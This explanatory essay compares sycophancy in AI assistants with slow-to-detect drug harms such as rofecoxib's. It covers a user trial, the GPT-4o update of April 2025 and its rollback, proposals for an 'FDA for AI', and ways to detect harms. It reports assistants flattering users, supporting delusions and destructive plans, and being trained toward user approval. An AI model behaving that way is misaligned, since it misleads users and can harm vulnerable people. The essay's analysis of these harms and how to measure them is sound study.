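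The main trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, while a control group used none. Users of the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also more inclined to seek advice from the assistant relative to friends and family, though they spent no less time with other people. Because both groups used an assistant, these differences measure the effect of sycophancy rather than of AI use itself.

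Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals normally differ), which is nearly invisible in any one person. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if both assistants had the same effect.

The same shift matters more at the low end of the scale. Suppose that 5% of people are dissatisfied enough with their social lives for it to count as a problem. If sycophancy lowers everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, the share rises to 7.4%, a relative risk of about 1.5. Among 100 million regular users, that would be 2.4 million more people with the problem.

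The calculation shows how a mild tendency could do widespread harm, but it is not an estimate of harm done. With four groups of equal size, the trial's result is compatible with a range from 5.5% to 9.8%. The researchers labelled satisfaction an exploratory measure, three weeks is short, and the effect may vary from person to person. They also made the assistant sycophantic on purpose, so the effect for a commercial product depends on how sycophantic that product is. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes two user studies, one on discussing opinions and one on revising emails, that address this by assigning people to assistants with different levels of sycophancy.

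Any benefits must be weighed against the risks. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users felt more emotionally supported by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one but rated its practical advice no better. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Claude's users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion. A company that trains its models to win approval may therefore strengthen the tendency unintentionally.

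### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. The company described the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

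Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the behaviour of users given the new version with that of users on the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The approval trials for rofecoxib similarly measured whether the drug did what it was meant to do, and it did. None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

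Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI relied on the favourable test results instead and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The FDA's medical officer faced a similar choice over the small excess of cardiovascular events in rofecoxib's six-week studies. In both cases the warning was too weak to prove harm but strong enough to justify a test designed to look for it, and such a test would have cost much less for OpenAI's model than for the drug.

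OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than four years after Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA.

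Exposure nevertheless grew quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them had the new version for four days, they accumulated about 5.5 million person-years of exposure, three quarters of the reconstructed total for American rofecoxib users over five years. The comparison is rough, because a person who opened ChatGPT once that week had far less exposure than a patient who took a pill every day. Still, a change that a company reverses within days can produce about as many person-years of exposure as a widely used drug does over several years.

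The reversal was also fast because the problem was obvious. Any user could see the flattery in a single conversation, which makes it more like valdecoxib's skin reactions than rofecoxib's heart attacks. If the update had made GPT-4o only a little more agreeable, the A/B test would still have looked good, few users would have complained, and OpenAI might have kept it. The version it restored was more balanced but still somewhat sycophantic.

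OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers and announce even subtle updates. As with the FDA's first reforms after rofecoxib, the organisation that made the mistake wrote its own new procedures.

Users can also lose something they value when a company removes a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, many people complained that it lacked the personality of GPT-4o, to which they had become attached. Within days, OpenAI restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users credited ChatGPT's validation with improving their mental health, while others said it encouraged isolation or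 that they could no longer trust its feedback. These accounts are evidence of what people value, but they cannot show whether users would have done as well with a warm assistant that also disagreed with them when it should.

### Proposals to regulate AI like drugs

The idea of an "FDA for AI" is older than ChatGPT, and its supporters borrow different parts of the FDA. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British research paper, draws mainly on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. It proposes that regulators approve, before release, foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products run on. Developers would have to show that a model is safe, with outside audits. After release, they would report incidents and near misses, and regulators could make them restrict or withdraw a harmful model.

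*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the American research organisation AI Now Institute, argues that the FDA's greatest strength is its control over entry to the market, because companies cooperate most when they need permission. The institute also values the FDA's requirement that companies prove their products work, since nobody can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits. It credits the agency with forcing companies to produce information they would not otherwise have collected. The report takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

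The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to review the foundation model, where a flaw can spread to every product that depends on it, and to review risky uses separately. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review works best for a specific application, because regulators cannot list in advance everything that a general-purpose model might do wrong. For sycophancy, the argument for testing the foundation model is stronger, because sycophancy is a known tendency that developers can measure, and it can carry over into products for tutoring, companionship or medical advice. AI Now's objection still holds for tendencies that nobody has thought of yet.

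Politicians and prominent scientists have since taken up the comparison. In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a planned federal framework with the FDA. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) explains that the resemblance was slight. The draft order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models, ruled out licensing and assigned classified testing to the National Security Agency, whereas the FDA is a civilian regulator that publishes its evaluations. President Trump postponed the signing in May, hours before it was due. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

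The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that the FDA has delayed promising medicines and that pre-approval would delay AI too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects on constitutional grounds that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech resembles censorship in advance. It recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to concrete threats instead.

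Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, warns that an agency with power over releases could come under the industry's influence or punish companies for political reasons. But Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the informal federal process that emerged in 2026 may be worse. The government's use of export controls led Anthropic to shut down its newest models for weeks, and the government published no standard that the models had failed. The FDA at least has to give technical reasons that a company can challenge.

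The rofecoxib case weakens both the argument for requiring approval before release and the argument against oversight. The FDA required approval, and rofecoxib received it because the trials were too small to detect the added risk and were designed for a different purpose. An AI regulator that approved models based on general tests would probably have approved the April 2025 update as well. But most of the powers that would have helped with rofecoxib, such as ordering a study or a new warning, apply after approval. Congress could create similar powers for AI without requiring a licence for every release, which would address much of the concern about delaying releases.

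The FDA's own work on AI has a narrower scope. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), a category that does not include a general assistant answering questions about a divorce.

### Tools for finding a slight harm

AI companies routinely run randomised trials in the form of A/B tests, but these tests haven't measured the right outcome. The formula for trial size shows how many people OpenAI would have needed for a trial that counted signs of psychosis or mania in two randomly chosen groups of users. The table assumes that 0.07% of people using the older version are flagged for such signs each week. The last column also assumes that two thirds of those flags are false alarms, and that false alarms are equally common in both groups.

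| True increase in risk | Users needed for one week, if every flag is correct | Users needed if two thirds are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84,000 | 620,000 |
| 50% | 290,000 | 2.3 million |
| 30% | 760,000 | 6.3 million |
| 10% | 6.3 million | 55 million |

Even with a poor detector, OpenAI could detect a 30% increase in flagged distress from a week of data on less than 1% of its users. Low statistical power, which limited every study of rofecoxib, is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a company with a widely used assistant.

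The outcome measure is a bigger problem. A warmer model might lead more people to mention suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the flagged share even if nobody was worse off, much as publicity and lawsuits inflated the reports about rofecoxib. A colder model might lower the share by driving distressed people away. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask users about their lives outside the chat, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, or follow them in medical records with their consent.

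Tests that use prepared conversations are not skewed by which users confide in which models, and developers can run them before anyone is exposed. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use because the company deliberately chose hard cases. The scores also measure what the model writes, not what happens to the user. Similarly, doctors counted ulcers by endoscopy before anyone knew whether rofecoxib prevented serious bleeding.

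A staged release limits the damage while a company collects better data. If it first gives an update to 1% of 800 million users for a week, 8 million people are exposed, more than enough to detect a 30% increase in the table, given an equally large comparison group. To detect a harm that develops more slowly, the company could keep a random group on the older model for months. This would be an AI equivalent of APPROVe, though it raises an ethical problem if the new version fixes a known danger, and users may switch to a competitor.

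Comparing a new model with an older one can also miss a harm they share. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies and found that sycophancy was widespread. If an old and a new assistant are equally sycophantic, an A/B test will correctly show no difference between them, just as trials showed little difference between COX-2 inhibitors and diclofenac. To measure the total effect, a company needs a comparison group that uses a deliberately neutral assistant or no assistant.

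Active surveillance has already led to at least one reversal. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) notes that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, because the company's systems were flagging more content than before. This seems to have been the first rollback of its kind. In April, OpenAI had acted only after a public outcry. But such surveillance detects only the behaviour a company has chosen to measure.

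Outsiders have much less data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* relies on posts to a public forum, where people who love or hate a new model are more likely to write than those who hardly notice it. A better arrangement could follow the FDA's Sentinel system, in which insurers keep their records and return only totals. Sharma and colleagues have built part of what an AI version would need. Their software summarises conversations without showing them to researchers, and they published the definitions and instructions it uses, so other companies could count the same things in the same way. No law requires those companies to do so or to answer outsiders' questions.

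State AI laws rely mostly on incident reports. California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. These laws target rare and dramatic events, such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model. Like side-effect reports, incident reports are poorly suited to detecting slight, common harms, because a small increase in divorces, bad investments or loneliness among users would not produce an incident to report.

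Reports by doctors have the same limits. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The chat excerpts are useful evidence of how a model can fail, but drugs had induced the episode, and one case cannot show whether he would have recovered sooner without the chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) reviewed such reports and proposed that sycophancy acts on people who are already vulnerable, but they called this explanation provisional.

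Searching hospital records systematically can find cases that nobody reported. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched behavioural health notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI and kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two of the researchers then separated harmless uses, such as looking up recipes, from chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse. This method finds a case only if a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. Clinicians are more likely to ask now than in 2022, so a rising count would not by itself mean that the risk is rising.

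### How models differ from drugs

A mild tendency in a model is easier to deal with than a drug's side effect. A company can change a model for everyone within a day, without recalling anything from pharmacies or homes. The company knows which version each person used and for how long, whereas Graham had to estimate exposure from prescriptions. It may also be able to remove the harm and keep the benefit. Merck could not make rofecoxib spare prostacyclin, but a developer can train an assistant to be less sycophantic. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the neutral version gave equally useful information.

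Harms from AI models are also harder to identify. Doctors on the VIGOR and APPROVe committees could decide from medical records whether a patient had had a heart attack, but experts have no comparable definition of a distorted belief or an unhealthy attachment. Even when OpenAI asked clinicians only whether a model's reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement if each clinician rated half the replies desirable.

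Models also change faster than slow harms develop. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. If a harm takes a year of regular use to appear, the model that caused it may no longer exist by the time researchers have measured it, and several versions will have contributed. In APPROVe, patients on rofecoxib took the same 25 mg tablet throughout the trial. AI researchers may have to study a tendency across versions, treating differences in its strength like differences in a drug's dose.

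An AI developer holds the records of its assistant's conversations, so it decides which questions to study with them. Merck had similar control over its trial data, but Graham could study rofecoxib in Kaiser's records without the company's help. Hospitals have the diagnoses of people who use an assistant, but nobody routinely links them to the conversations.

Finally, a tendency in one model reaches all of its users at once, and some harms depend on that. Suppose that 50 million voters consult the same assistant and a slight political lean moves one in 200 of them from one candidate to the other. The margin between the candidates changes by 500,000 votes, though hardly any of those voters is personally harmed. Sycophancy is more likely to push people apart than to move them all in one direction, because it favours whatever each user already thinks. The argument that the number of users does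 not affect the balance of benefit and risk assumes that harms simply add up from one person to the next, as heart attacks do. The harm from a changed election result does not add up this way, because it depends on the combined shift in votes.
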